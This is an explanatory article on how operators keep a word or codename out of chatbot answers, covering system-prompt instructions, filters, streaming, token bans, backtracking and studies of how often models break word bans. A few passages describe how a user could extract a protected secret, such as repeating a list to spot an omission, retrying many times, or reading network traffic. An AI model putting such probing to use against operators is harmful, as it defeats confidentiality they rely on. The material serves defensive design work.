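# Blocking specific phrases in chatbot output: instructions, filters and how users get around them

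## What it means to block a phrase, and the places where it can be done

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Blocking a phrase means keeping a particular word, name or phrase out of the chatbot's answers. Usually the operator, the company or agency that runs the chatbot, wants the block, but a government may demand one and users may ask for one for themselves. A list of blocked phrases is called a blocklist. Cloud companies offer blocklists as a product feature. Microsoft, for example, lets customers of its Azure OpenAI Service add a custom blocklist of specific terms or of regular expressions, which are patterns that match many spellings at once.

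In an invented example, a company that sells home routers runs a support chatbot on its website. Its engineers are building an unannounced router codenamed "Larkspur", and the chatbot must never say that name. Some of the support articles the chatbot draws on mention Larkspur, because engineers wrote them for colleagues and nobody removed the name. Larkspur is also a garden flower and a city in California, so a customer could have an innocent reason to expect the word in an answer.

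### The path of one answer

A customer asks in a chat window whether a faster router is coming out soon. The window is part of the client, the software that runs in the user's browser, app or editor. The client sends the question to the server, a computer controlled by the operator or the firm that supplies the model. A user with some technical skill can inspect and change whatever runs on the client, but not what runs on the server.

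On the server, software combines the customer's question with other material to form the model's input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source: OpenAI itself (system), the company that built the application (developer), the end user, the model, or a tool such as a web search. The operator's part is commonly called the system prompt, which the University of Virginia defines as a hidden prompt that sets the rules of behaviour for the entire conversation. The router company's system prompt might describe the chatbot's job, set a friendly tone and end with the sentence "Never mention Larkspur."

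The prompt is the earliest and easiest place to stop the phrase, since the operator only has to write a sentence. The model receives that sentence as text alongside the customer's question, and training gives it extra weight. OpenAI trains its models to follow a chain of command in which a developer's instruction overrides a user's and OpenAI's own rules override both. Training does not produce perfect obedience. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation that turns up in real use.

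Many chatbots also look things up before they answer. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents and passes them to the model with the question. The router company's codename is most likely to reach the model this way. If a question about faster routers brings up an engineer's article that mentions Larkspur, the name will be in the model's input, a few lines from the instruction not to use it. Removing the name from the articles would eliminate that source, which no later measure does.

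Some operators use an input filter, separate software that inspects the user's message before it reaches the model. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the finished answer through classifiers that look for harmful content. An input filter could block any question that contains "Larkspur", but the customer in this case never typed the word. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that a model can produce forbidden content in reply to a harmless-looking question. An input filter therefore reduces the number of dangerous questions that reach the model but doesn't control its answers.

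The model then writes its response in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Claude models average about 3.5 English characters per token, according to Anthropic, so the eight letters of "Larkspur" would take two or three tokens, though the split varies by model. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text. The step then repeats with the longer text as input. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. A tester who asks about new routers once and gets a clean answer therefore has little evidence that the next customer who asks will get one too.

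Phrases can also be blocked inside this loop. In a token ban, whoever runs the model sets the probability of chosen tokens to zero. In backtracking, the software detects that "Larkspur" has appeared, returns to the point where the word began and generates again from there. Both methods act before the rest of the sentence exists, so the model can continue with different words and the customer need not see a gap. Applying a blocklist here is awkward because the list contains phrases while the loop works with tokens, and the tokens that spell "Larkspur" also appear in other words.

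By default, OpenAI's programming interface generates the whole answer before sending any of it. Long answers take time, so OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* describes an alternative called streaming, in which the server sends the beginning of an answer while the model is still generating the rest. This is why words often appear to run across a chatbot's screen. The pieces, or chunks, can split words. In traffic that Ablove and colleagues captured from the Chinese chatbot Kimi, an answer about the Opium Wars arrived as "The", then " Op", then "ium". "Larkspur" could likewise arrive as "Lark" and "spur", and software that searched each chunk separately would miss it.

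An output filter on the server checks the model's text before or while it is sent to the user. To catch an exact match split across two chunks, the filter has to join the new chunk to the end of the previous text. For an eight-letter word, the last seven characters are enough. If the company also wants to keep a fragment such as "Lark" off the screen, the filter has to hold those characters back until it has checked what follows, which slightly delays the answer. According to *StreamingConfigurations*, a technical page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS's filter for AI agents runs every 50 characters by default, and a larger interval means bigger chunks and fewer checks. In the page's example, an interval of 3 splits "Hello" into "Hel" and "lo".

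An operator who streams answers has to choose whether to scan text before or after sending it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options. In the default, synchronous mode, the filter holds each chunk until it has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, chunks go out without delay while the scan runs in the background, so unsuitable text can reach the user before the scan finishes, and the filter can then block only later chunks. That may be acceptable if the filter is meant to cut short a rambling or offensive answer, but it mostly defeats the purpose of blocking a single codename, which the user may already have seen. OpenAI cautions that streaming makes moderation harder because a partial answer may be more difficult to evaluate. The moderation scores it can return with an answer arrive only once the full text is available.

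Finally, the client displays the text, and software there can delete the word or replace it with asterisks. By this time the server has already sent the word to the user's device. Ablove and colleagues compared the text that reached the browser with the text it displayed and found that the two sometimes differed, which is how an answer in some Chinese chatbots can appear and then vanish. Blocking on the client changes what most people see, but a user who examines the network traffic can still find the word.

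### Why the phrase has to go

A phrase can be blocked in the prompt, at the generation step, in a server filter or in the client. These places differ in how reliably they can block it, and how reliable the block needs to be depends on why the phrase is being blocked.

Companies often want to block a word only because language models overuse it. One example in the *Model Spec* is a system message that tells the model never to use the word "delve". If the router company dislikes "delve", reducing it from every third answer to one in a hundred solves the problem. Customers aren't trying to extract the word, and nobody is embarrassed if it occasionally gets through. A filter that cut sentences in half to remove it would do more damage than the word does.

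A string that carries legal or commercial risk needs a stricter block. ChatGPT's apps used to stop with an error rather than produce any of a handful of personal names. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that many of these names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Suppose that another firm owns "Larkspur" as a trademark for networking equipment and its lawyers have written to the router company. Each appearance of the word is now a risk, so making it rare is not enough. Customers have no interest in the word and will neither try to elicit it nor notice its absence, so an exact search of every answer before it leaves the server fits the problem well.

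Secrecy is the hardest case, because someone wants the information. A journalist or a competitor may open the support chat only to learn what the company is building. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and uses it to answer questions, but does not disclose its text, its structure or even its existence. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a support assistant for a fictional Acme Corp. The developer has told the assistant that it cannot give refunds and that it should use empathetic language when explaining this. The assistant may share the refund rule with a customer who asks, but it may not reveal the instruction about empathy, even in paraphrase.

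The "delve" example also involves secrecy if a user asks whether the model's instructions include that word. "Yes" would reveal a confidential instruction and "No" would be a lie, so OpenAI wants the model to politely decline to confirm or deny it. The company concedes that with some cleverly built questions, even a refusal gives the secret away. For example, a competitor who suspects that the codename is a flower could ask the chatbot to repeat "lavender, larkspur, lupin, marigold". If the chatbot repeats every name except larkspur, the omission reveals the codename. OpenAI's guidance permits a lie in such cases only as a last resort, where a higher-ranking instruction has explicitly marked the information as confidential or the user is plainly acting in bad faith.

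The instruction "Never mention Larkspur" could apply to the trademark case or the secrecy case, and an engineer can't tell which from the wording. The company has to decide which it means before it picks a method.

### Slips and attacks

A slip happens when the model produces the phrase without anyone trying to elicit it, for example when the engineer's article is in the input and the answer borrows a sentence from it. Slips occur in answers to ordinary questions, so an operator can estimate how often they happen by generating many answers to typical questions and counting those that contain the phrase. The share of answers that contain the phrase despite the block is the violation rate. If the chatbot gives 50,000 answers a week and the rate is one in 10,000, the company should expect "Larkspur" to appear in about five answers a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for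 the block.

This arithmetic does not hold for deliberate evasion. An attacker does not send typical questions, so a rate measured on typical questions is a poor guide to the attacker's chances. The attacker can also try repeatedly. If a trick has a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent for a hundred attempts. A real attacker would probably do better, since each failure gives a hint about what to change. If the block is meant to keep a name secret, one success is enough, because the block no longer protects the name once it is on a news site.

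The same measure can therefore suit one purpose and not another. An instruction that holds in 99 percent of answers works very well for avoiding "delve", but poorly for keeping a codename from a journalist who is willing to keep asking.

### Strings and ideas

A string is a sequence of characters. A computer can check whether an answer contains the string "Larkspur" in a fraction of a millisecond, and the result is a definite yes or no. Deciding whether the answer reveals the idea behind the string, that the company will soon release a faster router, takes judgement.

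A filter that looks for a forbidden string can miss a leak, and it can also block a harmless answer, which is a false positive. "Our next router, which is named after a tall blue garden flower" reveals nearly everything without containing the string. "We have sent the replacement to your address in Larkspur, California" would be blocked even though it reveals nothing about the router. A longer blocklist can add "larkspur" in lower case or "Lark-spur" with a hyphen, but it cannot list every sentence that hints at a new router.

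OpenAI applies the wider standard to secrets: the model should not disclose confidential content word for word, or in paraphrased or structural forms from which a user could reconstruct it. Only a system that responds to meaning can apply this rule, either the model itself, following its instructions, or a classifier, a second model that judges what a text conveys. Both can block harmless text or miss a disclosure, whereas a plain search for eight letters always determines correctly whether those letters are present.

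Sometimes the customer types the codename first, for example by asking about a rumour: "When does Larkspur come out?" A reply that begins "I have no information about Larkspur" is a violation under any literal test. The company may well object to it in the trademark case, but as a leak it is nearly harmless, since the customer supplied the word. OpenAI similarly allows its models to translate or summarise sensitive text that users provide, reasoning that a user who already has the content gains little from a new version of it. But the reply "Larkspur comes out in March", which also repeats the customer's word, confirms the rumour and gives a release date.

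## Telling the model not to use the phrase

An instruction such as "Never mention Larkspur" can be used with any chatbot and keeps the answer fluent, because the model picks other words as it writes. The instruction makes the word less likely, but the word can still appear.

The generation loop calculates token probabilities from scores, called logits, using a formula called softmax. The formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all tokens. The instruction is part of the input, so it affects the scores, and a well-trained model will usually give the first token of "Larkspur" a lower score than it would without the instruction. But e raised to any power is more than zero, so the token's probability stays above zero however low its score. The software also doesn't check the finished answer against the instruction.

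The word's probability after the instruction depends on its probability before it. Suppose the instruction lowers the word's score by 3, which divides its odds by about 20. A word that had a 5 percent chance of coming next drops to about 0.3 percent, and one that had a 50 percent chance drops to about 5 percent. A word that had a 95 percent chance still has about 49 percent. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before picking one, which can rule out a rare word but not one that the question makes likely. The risk is higher in long answers because the model could start the word at any step. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, the word appears in about 3 percent of 300-token answers.

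### Semantic pressure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how the starting probability affects obedience. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. Rana collected 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious single-word answer. They included idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts ("The capital of France is ___"), common-sense questions, short descriptions and surreal sentences. Rana accepted a prompt only if a second language model, which did not see the intended answer, gave the same word.

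Each prompt had two versions. The baseline told the model to answer with exactly one English word, and the other added a sentence that forbade the obvious answer by name. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted a violation whenever the forbidden word appeared as a whole word, regardless of case.

Semantic pressure, written P₀, is Rana's term for the model's inclination towards the word before any ban. It is the probability that the first word of the baseline answer is the forbidden word:

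P₀ = Σ P(spelling) × P(the word ends there)

The sum covers the word as given, in lower case, capitalised and in upper case, each with and without a space in front. If one of these spellings takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The second factor is the probability that the next token does not begin with a letter or digit, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". No two spellings can occur at once, so the sum is a probability between 0 and 1. A P₀ of 0.9 means that, without a ban, the model would output "Paris" about nine times in ten.

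| Semantic pressure (P₀) | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

Rana fitted a curve to the 40,000 answers:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

p is the probability of a violation, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. For P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and p is about 6 percent. For P₀ = 0.5, they are −1.57 and 17 percent, and for P₀ = 0.9, −0.47 and 39 percent. Even at P₀ = 1, where the model would certainly have said the word without the ban, the formula gives 45 percent, so the ban still works more than half the time.

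The curve fits the averages for the five groups of prompts closely (R² = 0.93), but it fits individual answers much less well (McFadden's pseudo-R², a similar measure, is 0.165). A company could use pressure to estimate how often the instruction will fail for a type of question, but not to predict whether it will fail in a single reply.

For the router company, pressure depends on everything in the input. A question about resetting a password gives "Larkspur" a P₀ close to zero. A question about the next router's name could give it a high P₀ if the search has just fetched the engineer's article, which contains the answer. The company can estimate the pressure by removing the ban from the prompt, asking typical questions and counting how often the name appears. Deleting the name from the articles lowers the pressure that the instruction has to overcome.

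Rana's test was harsher than most real conversations. The model had to give a one-word answer to a question whose right answer was the forbidden word, so it could not use a paraphrase such as "the city on the Seine". A support chatbot can paraphrase, for example by writing "a faster model". The experiment is therefore better evidence that obedience falls as the pressure to use a forbidden word rises than of how often an ordinary chatbot would use a banned phrase.

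### Where the instruction fails inside the model

Rana compared runs that followed the ban with runs that broke it to find where in the model they separate. Under the ban, the model's single most likely answer contained the forbidden word for 624 prompts and avoided it for 1,876. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana used a technique called the logit lens to convert the model's internal state after each layer into the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there.

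Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability in either group. Its probability rose in layers 22 to 27, where the groups began to differ. Among prompts with a pressure of 0.8 or more, the word reached a probability of 0.94 without the ban in prompts where the ban later failed, and 0.93 in those where it later worked. With the ban, it reached 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes.

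Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms it. In layer 27, for the same high-pressure prompts under the ban, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 when the model used the word and 9.7 when it avoided it. Attention lowered the score by 0.8 when the model used the word and 1.2 when it avoided it. Both parts contributed to the higher score in failures, but the feed-forward network made the larger difference, 2.7 compared with 0.4.

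These are correlations, so Rana also intervened directly. For 250 prompts, Rana copied the model's internal state from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying layers 0 to 17 changed nothing. When the model had avoided the forbidden word, copying layer 27 raised the word's probability by 0.38, which undid much of the ban's effect. When it had used the word anyway, copying layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so at that layer the ban had been making the word more likely.

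### Naming the word can make it more likely

A popular explanation for failed bans is that an instruction such as "Do not say Paris" primes the model to say "Paris" by mentioning it. Rana tested this by comparing the banned word's probability with and without the ban. The ban raised the probability in 27 percent of failures, but also in 13 percent of successes. In another 40 percent of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the word. It made little difference in the remaining third of failures.

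So priming explains only some of the failures. It matters most for words that would otherwise rarely come up. Only 62 prompts with a pressure below 0.2 ended in failure, but in those the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. This is a problem for the router company, because "Larkspur" is unlikely to come up in most support chats unless the instruction mentions it.

Rana also looked for signs of priming in the attention data by testing whether the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". It did so in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes, so the pattern does not explain the failures. The paper's first version did not compare failures with successes and contained several calculation errors. Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version, so figures quoted from the original are out of date.

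In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues found a similar effect in people. Telling participants not to think about a white bear made the thought harder to avoid. Two teams have looked for something comparable in language models.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) built 5,000 prompts, each containing a topic, a "do not mention" instruction for some word, and up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They measured the probability of the forbidden word in nine open models. In most of them, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler. This rebound was strongest with filler about the same topic and weakest with repetitive filler. The exception was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little rebound or the reverse.

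This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The main test compared a short gap with a long gap after the same ban, and any recently mentioned word might be more likely after a short gap, whether or not it was forbidden. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, had also never been trained to follow instructions.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, had a model write actual text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 136 writing tasks such as describing an arctic environment, covering 17 concepts. Each task ran in five versions:

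- with no added instruction
- with a request to include the concept, such as a white bear
- with a ban that named the concept
- with a ban that only described it, as a large white mammal of the arctic
- with a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers

The concept's name appeared in 10 percent of answers with no added instruction and in 48 percent when the model had to include it. It never appeared under either ban on the concept, but zero in 136 answers is still compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent. The zero may also partly reflect the researchers' decision to exclude answers that named the concept from their analyses of suppression.

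Text written under the ban was still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text written with no instruction, by 0.012 on the similarity measure (95 percent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). Models told not to mention self-harm, for example, often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The ban that only described the concept produced a shift of the same size.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained simple classifiers to detect each concept in the model's internal activity. The signal was strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when the prompt banned it and weakest when the prompt didn't mention it. They do not claim to have found a full white bear effect, in which the signal would have been strongest under the ban. Their result is good enough for a trademark lawyer, who only needs the string kept out of the output, but more worrying for someone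 guarding a secret, although the average shift was small.

The zero here and the 44 percent in Rana's hardest group are compatible, even though both models are small, because the tasks differ. A model can usually describe the arctic without mentioning a bear, for example by writing about ice, but it can't name the capital of France without saying "Paris".

### How far this carries over to current models

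Rana studied one model with 7 billion parameters and did not claim that the numbers hold for other models. Tests on stronger models suggest that violations are much rarer but still occur.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, measured how often seven models obeyed an instruction to avoid given keywords. The open models' rates ranged from 75 percent (Mixtral-8x7B) to 91 percent (DeepSeek-R1 8B), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 99.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.9 percent. Size alone does not explain the gap, since Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B. At the unrounded rates, a chatbot that gives 50,000 answers a week would still break the instruction about 30 times with Gemini and 200 times with Claude, if its codename came up under the same conditions as the test's keywords.

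*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 simultaneous rules, and software checked every rule. When the only rule was to avoid a given word, the models followed it 98 percent of the time. They followed it 90 percent of the time across the whole test, and about 87 percent when it was one of eight or more rules.

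Bans on words held up very well by the test's standards. With eight rules in force, the models followed the average rule 41 percent of the time and met all eight in 5.7 percent of answers. They had far more trouble with exact word counts and sentence structures than with forbidden words. A company whose system prompt has grown to dozens of rules can expect the model to follow its phrase ban more often than most of the other rules, but less often than when the ban was the only rule.

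The true rates for finished answers may be somewhat higher, because three of the models often left out the tags that were supposed to mark the final answer. The software then checked the entire response, which could include the model's reasoning, and counted a sentence such as "I must avoid the word solar" as a violation. Vasileva found the same problem with a rule against using a particular letter. Of 5,267 failures, 210 came from models that restated the rule and 989 from refusals whose explanation contained the letter. A support chatbot that replies "I'm not allowed to discuss Larkspur" also uses the banned word, and it confirms to the user that there is something about Larkspur to discuss.

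Neither of these tests varied semantic pressure. They show that strong models usually avoid an arbitrary word, but not how well they avoid one that is almost necessary to answer the question.

### The em dash

The em dash is a long dash that can replace a comma, colon or full stop. ChatGPT used it so often that many readers took it as a sign of machine writing, and for a long time users could not stop it by asking. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, one user said that ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed it had saved the preference, then kept using em dashes in the same conversation. Another selected a sentence and asked ChatGPT to remove the dash, but the new version also had one. A third suggested telling ChatGPT that it was a student who would get a mark of zero for a single em dash, but admitted that this was ridiculous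 and worked only sometimes.

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, a setting for standing preferences. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, the chatbot had not followed this instruction before. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* linked the change to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had just released and promoted as better at following instructions. The default style stayed the same, so each user still had to ask. Some users replied to Altman with examples of em dashes that had appeared anyway.

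In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how well such a request works in several models. Each model wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics under three conditions: no restriction, a ban on formatting such as headings and bullet points, and an added sentence forbidding em dashes. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No restriction | No formatting | No formatting or em dashes |
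|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Even when told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used more of them than the human writers in Freeburg's sample of published essays, who averaged 3.23. In 5,000-word essays, its rate under the ban rose to 6.97. Without a ban, Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes about as often as DeepSeek V3, but it stopped completely when told not to. A strong tendency to use the dash therefore makes a ban harder to follow, but how a company trains its model to follow instructions matters too. OpenAI had also reduced the tendency itself in GPT-5.4.

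### The goblins

In April 2026 readers found an odd sentence in the published system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extended the ban to all other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The prompt contained the sentence twice, as Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* pointed out.

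OpenAI explained the reason in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began to look for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could then choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times more per response than the rest of ChatGPT.

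The cause was a training reward meant to encourage a nerdy tone, which also favoured metaphors about creatures. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and the model becomes more likely to write in the rewarded style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, the nerdy-tone reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined.

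The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's own answers, including their verbal tics, became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

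OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still overused creature words. The sentence in the Codex prompt was a stopgap that could help only in software that included it. Gizmodo reported that a Google employee's agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 in a different program, had used "goblin" several times in one day, roughly as a person might use "thingy".

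The stopgap was also easy to remove, because Codex keeps a copy of its instructions on the user's computer. OpenAI published a command that deletes the goblin lines and starts the program without them. Removing the instruction is harmless when it only affects style, but this method would not keep a secret from users.

Changing the training reduces the model's underlying tendency to use the phrase, which an instruction cannot do. But it took OpenAI months, and a router company that rents its model cannot do it.

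### What improves an instruction

A common tip is to tell the model what to do instead of what to avoid. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested this on up to 13 models by wording the same requirement in different ways. When the task was to use a keyword exactly once, six models complied 77 percent of the time if the instruction was phrased positively, 55 percent if it used "do not" and 44 percent if it used "avoid".

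That result is less discouraging than it looks for someone who wants to ban a word. Across all seven models in the keyword test, the share of answers that omitted the keyword entirely rose from 23 percent with the positive wording to 59 percent with "avoid". The test counted these omissions as errors, but a ban is meant to produce them.

The order and length of the sentence also matter. In tests that asked for an exact word count, nine models complied 55 percent of the time with a short positive instruction and 48 percent with a longer one. When the number came at the end of the sentence, they complied only 37 percent of the time, close to the 34 percent for "avoid". In a test with JSON, a structured data format, the pattern reversed and "avoid" did best. So the evidence favours a short sentence that gives the requirement early, but only for some tasks, and Zhan and colleagues did not test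 bans on a word. The router company could try "Refer to any unreleased product as 'a future model'", which gives the chatbot something to write in place of the name, but this is a sensible guess that the company would have to test.

Rana suggests naming a category instead of the word, for example "Do not mention any cities", but expects this to help only where mentioning the word primes the model, and leaves testing it to future work. The closest evidence comes from Ramnauth and Scassellati, who found that banning a word by description removed the literal word as completely as banning it by name, but was no better at removing its meaning.

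Banning a category instead of a specific phrase also helps protect a secret, because a user who extracts the system prompt won't find the codename in it. The drawback is that the model has to recognise "Larkspur" as an unannounced product when the name appears in an article. A category also forbids more than the original word did. OpenAI's ban on mentioning creatures needed an exception because some programmers write games about goblins.

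Letting the model reason before it answers has helped in at least one test. In a word-guessing game from *Don't Say It!* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's score for obeying its list of forbidden words fell to 72.2 percent with reasoning switched off. Vasileva found no such benefit when models had to plan an answer under many rules at once. Asking them to check and revise a finished answer raised the share of answers that met every rule by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. An operator that uses reasoning for this purpose should hide it from the user, because a model working out how to avoid "Larkspur" is likely to write the name in its reasoning.

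Cutting other rules from the prompt has better support, given the drop from 98 to 87 percent in Vasileva's test. Stating the ban twice, as OpenAI did, or inventing a strict professor may also help, but neither is backed by a measurement. Rana advises adding an output filter where a single violation would be serious.

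## Preventing the phrase while the text is being generated

An instruction lowers a word's score only as far as the model's training allows. Whoever controls the generation loop can also change the score directly, or let the model write freely and go back whenever a forbidden phrase appears. These methods are stricter than an instruction, but they control only which characters appear and do not give the model a good alternative.

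### Token bans

A token ban adds a fixed number, called a bias, to a token's score before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score zᵢ and the bias bᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + bⱼ)

A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by e^b. Tokens that nobody has banned have a bias of zero. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. At −100, even a token with a 99 percent chance of coming next drops below one chance in 10⁴¹. Software that runs an open model can set a token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero.

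When a token is banned, the other tokens share its probability in proportion to what they already had. Suppose the next token is "Lark" with a probability of 60 percent, "new" with 30 percent and "future" with 10 percent. Banning "Lark" raises "new" to 75 percent and "future" to 25 percent. In an example from OpenAI, a model finishing "To make soup, you'll need a" may write "saucepan" when "pot" is banned.

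The ban applies to individual tokens, so an operator who wants to block a word may have to ban several. OpenAI's *Using logit bias to define token probability* gives the example of "time", which is token 2435 in one of its tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. With a space in front, the word is token 640. The model would normally choose the version with the space after "Once upon a", so banning only 2435 would have no effect there. "Time" with a capital letter may be another token. OpenAI also warns that a banned word can still appear as a sequence of other tokens.

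Longer words cause the opposite problem. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokeniser might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" blocks "catatonic", but it also blocks "cat" itself and every other word that starts with that token. If "Larkspur" consists of "Lark" and "spur", the router company could ban the first token and lose the surname "Larkin", or ban the second and lose the verb "spur". Neither ban would stop the model from assembling the name from smaller pieces such as "L", "arks" and "pur". Banning those as well would block far more words.

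The company wants to ban "spur" only when it follows "Lark". A fixed list of biases cannot do this, because it applies the same biases at every step.

### Who can still use them

Token bans are becoming less widely available. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, still documents the setting, called logit_bias, and lists models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI warns there that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, may not support every setting. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, says that reasoning models do not accept token biases, and its list of those models runs from o1 to GPT-5.5.

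Customers may not be able to avoid the restriction by switching reasoning off, because OpenAI says it cannot be switched off in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which answer without a reasoning stage, are still on sale and are more likely to support a token ban. A company that wants one may have to choose an older model, which could follow the company's other instructions less well.

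OpenAI's interface has another setting that works on strings. A customer can name up to four stop sequences. The model stops generating when it reaches one, and OpenAI returns the text without the sequence. With "Larkspur" as a stop sequence, the customer might receive only "Our next router is the", and would still need software to detect the broken sentence and request another answer. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini do not support this setting either.

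None of these limits apply to an operator that runs an open model on its own computers, because the operator controls the whole generation loop and can use every method in this section.

### Backtracking

Backtracking waits until the whole phrase has appeared. The Antislop Sampler, free software from Paech and colleagues, does this in five steps:

1. The model generates a token, and the sampler stores it with the probabilities of the alternatives.
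2. The sampler searches the text for every pattern on its blocklist.
3. If it finds one, it returns to the token where the pattern began.
4. It lowers that token's probability and picks again.
5. If the same token wins again, the sampler lets it stand and ignores the match from then on, because it would otherwise loop forever.

The sampler therefore allows the word "cat" unless "atonic" follows it. Even then, it makes "cat" less likely only at that position. The patterns can be words, phrases or regular expressions, so the sampler can also block sentence structures such as "It's not X, it's Y".

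A setting called the ban strength, *s*, determines how far the probability falls:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

At *s* = 0 the probability stays the same, and at *s* = 1 it falls by a factor of ten billion. Values in between produce what Paech and colleagues call a soft ban, which discourages a word but still allows it when no other word fits.

In the paper's worked example, "tapestry" is on the blocklist, *s* is 0.2 and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After writing "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. The sampler multiplies the probability of "Tapestry" by 10⁻², which lowers it to 0.0099. It then applies a filter called min-p, set here to discard every token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. "Mural" is now about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", so the filter removes it and "Tapestry"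 stays. If *s* were 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001, below that of "Mural".

To test soft bans, Paech and colleagues asked a model for stories that had to include a banned phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler allowed the phrases in these stories while still removing 90 percent of banned patterns from ordinary writing. A soft ban would therefore suit a company that wants its chatbot to stop overusing "delve" but still be able to explain the word if a customer asks. It would not suit a company protecting confidential information, because the ban gives way when the context strongly calls for the banned phrase, and journalists design their questions to create such contexts.

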